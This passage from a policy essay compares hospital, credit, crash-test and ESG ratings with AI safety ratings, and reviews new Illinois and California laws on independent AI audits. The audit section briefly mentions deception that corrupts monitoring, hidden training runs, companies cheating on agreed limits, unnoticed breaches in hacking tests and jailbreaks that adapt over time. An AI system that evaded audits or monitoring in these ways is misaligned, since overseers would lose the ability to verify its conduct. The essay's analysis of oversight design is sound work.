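The two sides' experts disagreed about whether the change had affected the grades. Leapfrog's expert removed the four scores, spread their weight over the remaining measures and found the grades stayed the same. The hospitals' expert used averages for all seven missing survey scores in the structure and process half of the grade and reached a different conclusion. Middlebrooks found no conclusive answer. He thought a hospital's true quality was largely irrelevant if the grade misled people about what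 Leapfrog had measured.

The judge also found that the grades had harmed people. One man came to a hospital with an open fracture of his finger, but left against medical advice after his daughter saw the hospital's grade. The judge ordered Leapfrog to withdraw three editions of the five hospitals' grades and to send corrections to everyone who had paid to license the grades. Leapfrog also can't lower these hospitals' future grades for withholding data.

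The ruling may be overturned on appeal. In *Leapfrog Group's legal defeat underscores challenges of rating hospital quality* (Bannow, 2026), law professor Barak Richman says the law should protect the people being sold to, not the business being evaluated. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, called the decision a threat to free speech in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* and said the disputed scores were unlikely to have changed the grades. The Leapfrog Group (2026) filed its opening brief on 10 September. Its reply was due by 18 December, according to the schedule in the Eleventh Circuit's *Good Samaritan Medical Center, Inc. v. Leapfrog Group* (2026), so the case was still open in early December.

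The Florida decision doesn't directly contradict the one about ARG/US, because the hospitals did not have to prove defamation. A rater can have a protected opinion about safety and still mislead people about how it reached that opinion.

### How a rater can score silence

A rater can avoid much of Leapfrog's trouble by saying openly that it measures disclosure, as Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index does. A safety grade needs more explanation. The Future of Life Institute is more open about missing information than Leapfrog was. It writes "Not Mentioned" in its grading sheets, and its scorecard shows which companies answered the survey. But a reader who sees only DeepSeek's F in risk assessment may think its model failed a test.

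The Florida order binds only Leapfrog and concerns only the five hospitals. If another court applied the same terms to the AI Safety Index, the institute would probably have to remove the indicator that gives credit for answering its survey. It might also have to stop lowering grades when companies don't publish test results, which would be a much larger change.

A rater could instead withhold the grade, as ARG/US routinely does after accidents. When an East Coast Jets plane crashed in 2008, killing eight people, ARG/US replaced the airline's Platinum rating with "not rated". The airline challenged the change, and AIN's *ARG/US Prevails in Charter Safety Rating Challenge* (2008) reported that ARG/US quickly won.

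Withholding grades leaves the public with less information. After the Florida ruling, Leapfrog stopped grading hospitals that didn't take part, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026). *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (Mayer, 2026) reports that about 450 hospitals had no grade in the spring edition. A hospital with a bad record can now avoid a bad grade by not taking part. An AI rater could reduce this problem by grading companies that don't take part only on evidence it can gather without them, such as tests of their public models, and printing "not disclosed" beside everything else.

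If a rater wants to treat a company's failure to answer its survey as a sign of poor safety, it should first check that assumption. It could compare companies that answer with those that don't, using tests that cover both groups. It should then publish the comparison, have its expert panel vote on the scoring rule and record the reasons. It should explain the rule next to the grade, because even professional readers can miss an explanation placed elsewhere. Humana Military, a health insurer, wrote to several of the Florida hospitals about their "performance on safety measures", apparently without realising that missing survey answers had affected the grades.

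Raters should also let companies correct factual entries before publication, and keep the evidence and prompts behind each score. They can't promise reviewers complete confidentiality, since a court can order a rater to hand over individual grades and emails. A rater's commercial interests may also come up in court. Bannow reported that most of Leapfrog's revenue came from licensing logos and other materials to hospitals to promote their grades, and the judge noted that more survey participation made Leapfrog's data more valuable to sell.

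## What happened when credit and car-safety ratings entered law

Officials have to look outside AI to see what happens when a private grade gains legal force. American regulators wrote credit ratings into hundreds of rules, then spent more than a decade taking them out. Car-safety ratings have guided government purchases for years with much less trouble. The European Union is trying a third approach for ESG ratings, supervising the raters without endorsing their grades.

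### How American bank rules came to depend on credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The usual scale runs from AAA, the safest, to D, for a borrower that has defaulted. John Moody published his first ratings, of railroad bonds, in 1909. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, describes how regulators began to use ratings. In 1930 Gustav Osterhus of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York devised a way to express the safety of a bank's bond portfolio as one number based on ratings.

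In September 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, ruled that a bank could value a bond rated BBB or better at the price it had paid, but had to write off part of the value of a lower-rated one. Suppose a bank had paid $100,000 for a bond that would now sell for $70,000. The bank's accounts could still show $100,000 if the bond was rated BBB, but if it was rated BB, the bank had to record part of the $30,000 loss. A bank with enough such losses could look insolvent.

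In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and banned national banks from buying bonds that were mainly speculative. A note to the ruling referred banks to "recognized rating manuals" for a definition and, in doubtful cases, required support from at least two. More than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 listed bonds failed the test.

Missouri's bankers' association objected that nothing in the agencies' records justified giving them this power, and other critics warned that banks would trust the grades too much. Three months later the Comptroller, J.F.T. O'Connor, replied that bank directors were still responsible for their investments and that he hadn't meant to delegate the job to the agencies. But a director who thought a low-rated bond was safe now had little chance to act on that opinion.

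Agencies had previously rated bonds after companies issued them. The ruling also gave companies that hoped to sell bonds to banks a reason to get a rating first.

The rules of the 1930s didn't specify which agencies counted, so a new agency could still compete. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, made this much harder in 1975 with a rule on how much capital brokers must hold. (Partnoy dates the rule to 1973, but cites a notice of proposed amendments.) When a broker calculates its capital, it deducts a percentage, called a haircut, from the market value of each security it owns. The new rule varied the haircut according to grades from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". To use invented figures, if a better grade reduced the haircut on a $10 million bond from 15% to 2%, the bond would count as $9.8 million instead of $8.5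 million, giving the broker $1.3 million more in capital.

The rule didn't define the new category, and this omission in practice protected the agencies the SEC already recognised. White (2009), an economist who testified to the Senate banking committee, said only three recognised agencies were left by the end of 2000: Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other regulators used the SEC's category in their own rules on banking, pensions, insurance and housing.

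By then the companies that issued bonds paid most of the agencies' fees. Many investors could not legally hold a bond without a good grade, so issuers needed one to sell to them, and only a few agencies could provide it.

### Partnoy's argument that agencies sold permission

Partnoy argues that these rules changed what the agencies were selling. Without them, an agency sells information, and it loses customers if its grades are unreliable. Once a rule depends on its grades, the agency also sells what Partnoy calls a "regulatory license", meaning the legal advantages that come with a high grade.

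His example is a private company that grades meat. At first, buyers pay attention to the grades only if they are accurate. Then the government lets people buy only meat that an approved company has marked Grade A. The company can now mark meat bulked out with fat and filler Grade A and still keep its customers, as long as the government doesn't withdraw the company's approval.

The argument can be put as a sum:

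Value of a good grade to the issuer = value of the information + value of the legal permission

Suppose a company sells $100 million of bonds. Investors who trust the rating agency accept an interest rate 0.1 percentage points lower because of the grade, which saves the company $100,000 a year. The grade also lets banks buy the bonds, and the extra demand lowers the rate by another 0.3 points, saving $300,000 a year. If investors stop trusting the agency, the company loses only the first saving, so it would still pay up to $300,000 a year for the grade, even though investors would learn nothing from it.

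Much of Partnoy's historical evidence is about timing. Ratings became more important as regulators wrote them into more rules, first in the 1930s, soon after the crash had damaged the ratings' credibility, and again from the mid-1970s. Between 1940 and 1973 regulators added no major rules of this kind, and the importance of ratings changed little. This fits his theory, but the Depression and the credit crises of the early 1970s frightened investors as well as regulators, and investors might have wanted more ratings even without the new rules.

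Defenders of the agencies reply that the grades were informative. W. Braddock Hickman's 1958 study, which Partnoy cites, found that 10% of the debt with Moody's top rating defaulted between 1900 and 1943, compared with over 40% of the debt rated Ba. Partnoy answers that agencies often downgrade a company after the bad news is public, and that a downgrade can itself make a company's finances worse. Both effects would make ratings seem to predict defaults better than they do.

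The law may also explain only part of the agencies' power. *Limits of Dodd-Frank's Rating Agency Reform* (2013) attributes their privileged position to market norms as well as government favouritism. Partnoy himself describes private contracts in which the collateral a company must provide depends on its credit rating. Companies that choose to write ratings into their own contracts presumably find them useful or at least convenient.

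There is also a practical case for official use. Partnoy quotes a legal scholar, Rhodes, who thought regulators were less well equipped than the rating agencies to analyse bonds, so relying on ratings saved public resources. An AI regulator with few technical staff might find this persuasive. But Thomas McGuire, a senior executive at Moody's, opposed this role for ratings, warning in a 1995 speech that regulators' use of them was a "chronic sickness" in his own industry.

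### The mortgage crisis and section 939A

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans, many of them to borrowers with poor credit, and sold securities backed by the pools. Credit-rating agencies rated many of these securities AAA, so even investors restricted to very safe bonds could buy them.

Partnoy had by then also criticised the ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which repackage other debts. He argued that these securities existed because banks could profit from the agencies' mistakes. In a 2006 blog post, *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*, Varma agreed that regulators should stop using ratings but thought competition between the agencies would make this problem "a passing phase". Competition had not fixed it by the time the crisis came.

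The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. Investors had bought these securities believing they carried almost no risk. A downgrade isn't a default, and some investors eventually got their money back.

White argued that the consequences were so serious because regulation had given ratings "the force of law" and put a handful of firms at the centre of the bond market. When rules push thousands of institutions towards bonds that the same three agencies consider safe, one mistake can hurt all of them at once, whereas a bank that misjudges a bond on its own mostly harms itself. The rules weren't the only cause. Many investors bought mortgage securities because the yields were higher than on other AAA bonds.

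Congress responded in July 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act. According to the OCC's *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings*, federal agencies had a year under the section to review every regulation that referred to credit ratings or required their use in assessing creditworthiness. They then had to remove the references and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness they considered appropriate. These agencies included the OCC, which is the Comptroller's office and had given ratings their first formal legal role in 1931.

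Congress also changed several statutes itself. One passage of *Section 939*, as published by the University of Cincinnati College of Law, replaces a reference to recognised rating organisations with a requirement to meet the SEC's own standards.

Mollengarden, in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*, sums up the new policy in the title. In three of the rules, the change looked like this:

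| Rule | Former role of the rating | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| OCC rule on national banks' investments (2012) | Helped decide which bonds a bank could buy | The bank's own judgement that the issuer will probably repay in full and on time |
| SEC rule on brokers' capital (2014) | Set the haircut on a bond | The broker's own judgement, under written procedures, that the bond carries minimal credit risk |
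| SEC's Regulation M, on trading during a securities offering (2023) | Exempted highly rated bonds from some restrictions | A standard based on credit risk models |

Removing the references took much longer than Congress had allowed for reviewing them. HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule* reported that the ban was delaying U.S. adoption of new international rules on bank capital because those rules relied on ratings. According to Orrick's *Section 939A*, the Federal Reserve found that most of its own references were in capital requirements and expected to remove them along with other international reforms.

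The SEC (2014) removed credit ratings from its financial rules for brokers effective July 2014, almost four decades after introducing them. Peirce (2023) pointed out in *Statement on Final Rule to Implement Section 939A(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act* that the SEC was still removing references to ratings in June 2023, almost thirteen years after the Dodd-Frank Act. Lizarraga (2023), another SEC commissioner, supported removing ratings from Regulation M because reliance on misleading ratings had harmed the whole financial system.

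De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance*, attributes the form of the new rules partly to the lack of an alternative that everyone accepted. The replacements also have weaknesses. A small bank may have nobody who can analyse a complicated bond, and a bank that wants to buy a bond has a reason to judge it safe.

Many banks and investors have continued to consult ratings since Section 939A was enacted, which supports the view that the agencies' influence never came entirely from the law. This doesn't settle whether Partnoy's theory is right, though, because habits formed over decades of regulation could outlast the rules.

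### Car-safety stars and minimum standards

Car-safety ratings came into official use differently from credit ratings. The US government has published comparative crash-test results since the late 1970s, and Euro NCAP, whose members include governments, motoring clubs and insurers, has done so since 1997. Carmakers don't need a good rating from either programme to sell a car in the United States or the European Union, but every new car must meet separate minimum standards.

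The law can require carmakers to display a car's star rating without setting a minimum. Since 2007, window stickers on new cars in the United States have had to show the government's safety ratings, if the cars have been rated. Buyers can knowingly choose a three-star car, which a ban on such cars would prevent.

Automatic emergency braking, which stops or slows a car when the driver doesn't react in time, appeared in safety ratings before the law required it. Euro NCAP included it in its ratings from 2014. Carmakers could still sell cars without it, but had more trouble getting five stars for them. The European Union's Regulation 2019/2144 then required it in new types of car from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024.

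The regulation sets its own technical requirements and doesn't specify a star rating. The order of events doesn't prove that Euro NCAP's tests caused the law, because regulators had other evidence that the technology saved lives. But carmakers had been installing the technology for years before it became compulsory, so legislators knew the requirement was feasible.

Governments have also used star ratings when buying their own cars. Wong announced in *Australian Government to Lead the Way on Safer Vehicles* that new passenger cars for the Australian government's fleet would need at least four stars immediately and five from July 2011. The stars come from ANCAP, the Australasian counterpart of Euro NCAP. In *Government buying standards for transport 2017* (2017), Britain's Department for Transport required five Euro NCAP stars for cars that central government departments bought from the end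 of 2020.

The Australian rule now also limits how old a rating can be. According to ANCAP (2024), the government reduced the maximum age from six years to three in May 2024. The Department of Finance's *Vehicle selection policy* doesn't count the year of the rating, so in December 2026 a car with a 2023 rating qualifies and one with a 2022 rating doesn't. A car can therefore become ineligible without changing, because ANCAP's tests have become harder since it was rated.

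The Department of Finance also allows exceptions. If no suitable car meets all the requirements, which also cover emissions and value for money, the buyer must write a business case and get approval from the head of the agency or a delegate. Vehicles for operational police work, covert activities, defence and national security are exempt.

The fleet rule gives ANCAP some of the power that worried Partnoy, because a fifth star is now valuable to carmakers apart from the information it gives drivers. But the government buys only a small part of the new cars sold in Australia, so ANCAP still has to convince other buyers that its stars are meaningful. Researchers can also check the stars against real injuries and deaths, as they did in the crash studies described earlier. Official use of credit ratings was more dangerous because the rules covered much of the market and a mortgage security's faults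 could stay hidden for years.

### Supervising ESG raters without endorsing them

ESG ratings have been influential even though raters often disagree. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) tries to make the raters more trustworthy without deciding which of them is right. It requires them to get permission from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which also supervises credit rating agencies, but forbids ESMA and other public authorities to interfere with the ratings' content or methods.

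An authorised rater has several duties:

- It must publish its methods and main assumptions. If it combines environmental, social and governance scores into one grade, it must also publish the weights.
- Before it first rates a company, it must give at least two working days' notice, so that the company can point out factual errors. The company can't use this to influence the method or the result.
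- It can't sell consulting services to investors or companies, and its analysts can't own shares in the companies they rate.
- It must keep records for at least five years in enough detail for someone to reproduce the rating.
- It must state clearly that its ratings are its own opinion.

ESMA can inspect a rater's offices, suspend it, and fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover. It can't fine a rater simply because a highly rated company later causes an environmental disaster.

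The regulation lets raters decide how they are paid. Some sell their ratings to investors, while others charge the companies they rate, as credit rating agencies do. The regulation exempts nonprofits that publish ratings for non-commercial purposes, unless they charge companies for a rating or users for access to one.

It is too early to know whether these rules improve the ratings. They took effect on 2 July 2026, when ESMA had not yet authorised any raters, according to Mondaq's *ESG Ratings Regulation*. Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner Finance November 2026* reported that since 2 November, fund managers and other third parties have been able to distribute ratings only from raters that have applied to ESMA or are on its register. Britain will begin a similar regime in June 2028, which also prescribes no rating method, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *New FCA rules bring ESG rating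 providers into UK regulation*.

The European Union's regulation on ESG ratings covers how raters produce and distribute ratings, but not how people use them. A public buyer that sets a minimum ESG grade therefore can't treat a rater's authorisation as proof that the grade is a good measure of anything. Authorisation could make this mistake more likely, because a buyer may assume ESMA has checked the grades themselves.

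### How far AI ratings resemble the other three

AI safety ratings have something in common with each of these systems:

| | Credit ratings | Crash ratings | ESG ratings | AI safety ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly the issuers of bonds | Governments, motoring clubs, insurers and sometimes carmakers | Investors or rated companies | Donors, universities, or companies with other products to sell |
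| Can outcomes be measured? | Yes, from defaults | Yes, from deaths and injuries | Only partly, since the grades cover many kinds of outcome | Hardly at all so far |
| How fast the rated thing changes | Usually months or years, faster in a crisis | Usually years | Usually months or years | Sometimes days or weeks |
| Cost of a wrong grade | Many institutions can lose money at once | More deaths and injuries in one model of car | Investors put money into the wrong companies | Anything from an unhelpful chatbot to a dangerous weakness in many offices at once |

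Like the mortgage securities of 2006, AI models have a short track record. Rating agencies had seen house prices mostly rise, so they couldn't be sure how the securities they rated AAA would perform when prices fell. AI raters face the same uncertainty about how a new model will behave in situations their tests don't cover. If a government made one rating a condition of purchase, hundreds of offices might install the same model with an undiscovered fault.

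But no AI developer currently needs a grade to sell its products, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't charge companies for grading them, so there is no regulatory licence to sell. A law could create one. Suppose a statute exempted developers with an A from yearly inspections that cost them $2 million each. An A would be worth up to $2 million a year to a developer even if nobody trusted it. If the statute recognised three raters that charged for their grades, developers would have a reason to hire the most lenient one.

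AI model ratings are more like crash-test ratings than credit ratings, because a rater can put every developer's model through the same test. A government could adopt a rule like Australia's fleet rule, with a minimum result, an expiry date and written reasons for exceptions. But an AI rating would have to expire much sooner than three years, since a model from December 2023 is already obsolete.

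The comparison also fails because attackers adapt and crash-test barriers don't, so a model that resists today's jailbreaks may be easy to break next month even if it hasn't changed. And a government could require five-star cars for its fleet knowing that plenty were available, but requiring a B in the AI Safety Index would leave it with no suppliers. Legislators could more easily follow the example of emergency braking and create a legal duty from one indicator that several developers already satisfy, such as testing for dangerous capabilities.

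Practice ratings are closer to ESG ratings, since both judge a company's conduct largely from what it discloses. Rules like the European Union's for ESG ratings would affect AI raters very differently. The Future of Life Institute would probably be exempt as a nonprofit that publishes its grades for free. If it weren't exempt, it would have to explain how it combines indicators when each reviewer chooses the weights, and keep enough records for someone to reproduce the grades.

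Gray Swan might have to separate its ratings from some of its work for the developers it rates. A ban on consulting would also stop a rater from helping to write a safety framework and then grading it, as SaferAI did for G42. But SaferAI is a nonprofit, so the exemption might cover it, and the ban would then not apply to one of the clearest conflicts of interest among AI raters.

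## New laws on independent auditors of AI developers

Legislators who want an outside check on AI developers can require audits instead of giving legal force to private grades. In 2026, Illinois made audits compulsory for the largest developers, and California passed two laws about auditors.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. California and New York already had safety laws for large developers, but neither required such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*). OpenAI, which will have to pay for the audits, endorsed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations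 on Frontier AI Systems*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, has the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's SB 53. A developer that crosses them must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first crossing them, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, reported on its new models and avoided materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

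Suppose Company X promises in its framework that a safety committee will approve every model before release. SaferAI could give the company credit for the promise, but an auditor could compare the approval and release dates. If the committee approved a model a week after its release, the auditor would have to describe and explain the deviation.

The audit shares a weakness with ratings of safety frameworks. The Illinois law lets each developer define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company could set them too high, follow its framework exactly and get a clean report. The required audit also doesn't cover the law's duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers.

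The first audit reports may take a while. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have little conduct to examine. The Illinois General Assembly also set no deadline for finishing an audit, but it requires the company to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

A company that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can sue. If a court treated each missed year as one violation, a company that skipped three audits could owe up to $7 million. That is little for a company with revenue of at least $500 million, so the law probably relies on companies' concern for their reputations as well as fines.

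California legislators had considered compulsory audits a year earlier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require them from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left out the requirement. Illinois will need qualified auditors two years earlier than the committee thought realistic.

### California's two laws on auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of independent verification organisations, private auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire one. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognising these organisations and the procedures for withdrawing recognition. The bill's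 author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

SB 813, as signed by Newsom, makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over an injury caused by an AI model. Under an early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

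Ruth Marsh is the invented patient whose operation was postponed after an attack on a hospital. Under the early version of the law, Company X could have shown the court its certificate, and Marsh would have started the case at a disadvantage. Under the signed law, a good audit is one piece of evidence in the company's favour, and a bad one may help Marsh.

AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work and from seeking a job with the client during the audit. A firm also can't assign someone to an audit if they worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Legislators dropped a stricter rule that would have made auditors wait a year after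 an audit before joining the client.

Registered auditors describe their own standards and qualifications, so registration doesn't mean that the state has tested their skill. The register must state that California isn't endorsing them. The register may still be expensive to run. The Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

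### Outside evaluators in Europe

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for qualified outside evaluators, as well as the companies themselves, to test models that pose systemic risks. A company can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

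Companies that sign also promise to give outside evaluators free access to models after release and to send the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators. These evaluators test models, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company does what it promised. A developer that operates in both places could pass one check and fail the other.

### Federal proposals and voluntary pledges

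Congress has not required AI audits. DLA Piper (2026) reported in July that two federal legislators, one from each party, had released a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act". The draft would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered state officials to study a similar system.

A developer will be able to comply with the Illinois law by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits. Congress could still override the state law directly.

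Leading AI companies have also accepted an auditor clause in a voluntary White House accord, but a company that ignores the clause faces no fine like the one in Illinois. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. It is unconfirmed whether either company has given such evaluators access to its internal systems, or whether the evaluators may publish their findings without the company's consent.

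Embedded evaluators could learn of a problem within days, while an auditor who comes once a year might hear of it months later. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions, and the company has power over the evaluators if it can end the arrangement at will. To show that it has kept its pledge, a company would need to publish the evaluators' names, their contract terms and the limits on their access.

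### What an auditor could find that a rater can't

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, describes how much an auditor could establish with different amounts of access. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits became compulsory. Another works for Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of that bill. The proposal is nevertheless useful because it states what each level of audit would miss:

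| Level | Length and rough cost | Access beyond public evidence | What it could establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with and without safety filters; some internal documents | Whether one system shows dangerous abilities in standard tests | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
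| 2 | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, incident records, decision records, interviews across the company | Whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its rules for release | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, continuous monitoring, power to examine any decision | Whether there were major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
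| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Whether the company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues thought that the second level could be practical by mid-2026 and that the third and fourth might follow in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

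Even at the second level, an auditor could learn much more than public evidence shows. For example, it could read Google DeepMind's contracts with outside testers to check the company's claim about how it pays them. It could also repeat some of a company's safety tests to see whether the company had published only the favourable results.

An audit can still mislead people if it covers too little of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine a well-protected public product and overlook a more dangerous system that staff use internally. For example, an audit of the public version of ChatGPT would probably not have revealed the danger of the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

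Samples can also miss rare events. Suppose a company ran 10,000 hacking tests and three ended in a breach that nobody noticed. An auditor who read 500 of the logs, chosen at random, would have this chance of seeing at least one breach:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would have to read about 6,300 logs. Software that searched every log would be more practical, though it would have to be able to recognise a breach. A clean second-level audit is therefore good evidence that a company usually follows its rules, but weak evidence that it has had no serious accidents.

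The Illinois General Assembly didn't adopt these levels. Its law gives auditors all the materials reasonably necessary for their work and requires a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, which suggests something close to the second level. A first-level review may not be enough, since Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields.

### Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

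The three American laws regulate different parts of the process:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, if large, from 2028 | No | No |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The client |
| Who approves the auditor? | Nobody | The state recognises auditors that meet its criteria | The state registers auditors |
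| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria for auditors | The auditor's details, but not its audit reports |
| Who can challenge a decision? | No special procedure | The agency must still write the procedures for withdrawing recognition | An auditor can contest removal from the register |

All three laws let the company choose and pay its auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies had. Illinois and California forbid payments that depend on the audit's result, such as a bonus for a clean report. But a lenient auditor is still more likely than a strict one to be hired again the next year.

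Illinois could give auditors less reason to please the companies they audit, without spending tax money. It already plans to charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the law. The legislature could add the cost of audits to this charge and let the state's emergency management agency assign an auditor to each company, perhaps at random from a qualified list. But an agency with little knowledge of AI might choose badly, and there may be few qualified firms.

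Strict licensing criteria keep out incompetent auditors but may leave only two or three firms, as happened with credit ratings, while loose criteria let companies choose the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. It would help most if it re-examined a random sample of audits each year, since auditors wouldn't know in advance which reports would be checked.

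State officials in Illinois might not see everything the auditor writes. Companies can remove trade secrets, security details and some other information from the report, though they must explain what kind of information they removed and why. The law also allows redactions when the attorney general asks for the report, so a company could black out the evidence the attorney general needs to judge whether its redactions are justified. It would be better to let a small group of officials read the full report in a secure room.

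Companies also need a way to correct auditors' mistakes. Suppose an auditor overlooks a folder of results and wrongly reports that Company X released a model without testing it for hacking ability. Illinois requires the company to publish the report and provides no way to correct it. The company can post a reply, and if the attorney general sues, a court can examine the evidence for itself, but by then customers may have left.

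Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors before publication and send disputes over access to an independent mediator. The auditor should also record every change, so a later inspector can tell a corrected fact from a softened criticism. If someone finds a mistake after publication, the auditor should publish a dated correction alongside the original. California's rule that auditors keep their supporting documents for ten years would make it easier to find out how the mistake happened.

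### How much power a private auditor can have

American courts limit legislators' power to hand public decisions to private bodies. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, objecting that companies were regulating competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins, the Court allowed private boards to propose coal prices because a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

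The Court returned to this question in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidise telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit helps run the fund and estimates how much it will need. The FCC uses the estimate to set the companies' contributions. The challengers argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had passed some of it to the nonprofit. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It found that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance, and that the nonprofit only advised the FCC, which remained in charge.

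The audit laws easily fit this pattern. An Illinois auditor can report that a company broke the law, but the attorney general decides whether to sue and a court decides whether to impose a penalty. In California, a state agency decides which auditors to recognise. These cases were about Congress, but the federal guarantee of due process also restricts private regulation in the states, and state legislatures must follow their state constitutions as well.

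A court would be more likely to strike down a law that banned a developer from releasing a model until a private auditor approved it and gave the developer no way to ask a public official to review a refusal. The risk would grow if the auditor had ties to a competitor. A law that tied companies' legal duties to a private rater's future grades would raise a similar problem, because the rater could change those duties by changing its method. Such a law might still survive, since American regulators relied on private credit ratings for decades. But legislators would be safer naming a fixed edition of the rating and letting an agency override it.

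### Whether audits make ratings redundant

Audits could replace much of what practice ratings do now. The AI Safety Index's reviewers grade companies partly on claims that the Future of Life Institute can't check. Once an auditor with inside access has checked those claims, an outsider's opinion of them adds little. If ratings continued alongside audits, companies would also have to answer two sets of questions, and an official who saw a clean audit and a D grade for the same company might not know which to believe.

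But audits under the Illinois law will leave large gaps. They concern only catastrophic risks, which the law defines much as SB 53 does, so they won't reveal whether a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm herself. They also don't cover companies below the revenue threshold, such as a small maker of companion chatbots. And each audit measures a company against the company's own framework, so two companies with clean reports may have promised very different things. A buyer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI would still need someone to compare their promises.

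Raters could also evaluate the auditors. Suppose Auditor A finds serious deviations in one of ten audits, and Auditor B finds them in six of ten. Auditor A may be lenient, or it may have better clients. A rater could compare the two auditors' clients on public test results and later accidents. If Auditor A's clients did no better than Auditor B's, that would be a reason to inspect Auditor A's work.

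This would take time, because nine companies audited once a year would need more than two years to produce 20 reports. Even then, a gap as wide as one in ten reports against six in ten would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the auditors were equally strict and their clients equally careful. In the meantime, raters could look for obvious problems, such as an auditor that never interviews staff or a company that changes auditors after a bad report.

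The argument for keeping ratings is therefore strongest for model ratings and comparisons between companies. It is weakest for grades that mostly estimate whether a company keeps its promises, because an auditor is much better placed to check this.

### What auditors would have to publish

Raters can do this work only if the audit reports contain the right information and companies publish them. The laws in Illinois and California differ on both points:

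| Information a rater would need | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company complied, and where it fell short | Public, with redactions | In the report to the client |
| How the auditor worked and what it examined | Public, with redactions | Partly in the report to the client |
| Conflicts of interest and how the auditor handled them | Public, with redactions | Not specifically required in the report |
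| Gaps in the auditor's access or evidence | Not specifically required | In the report to the client |
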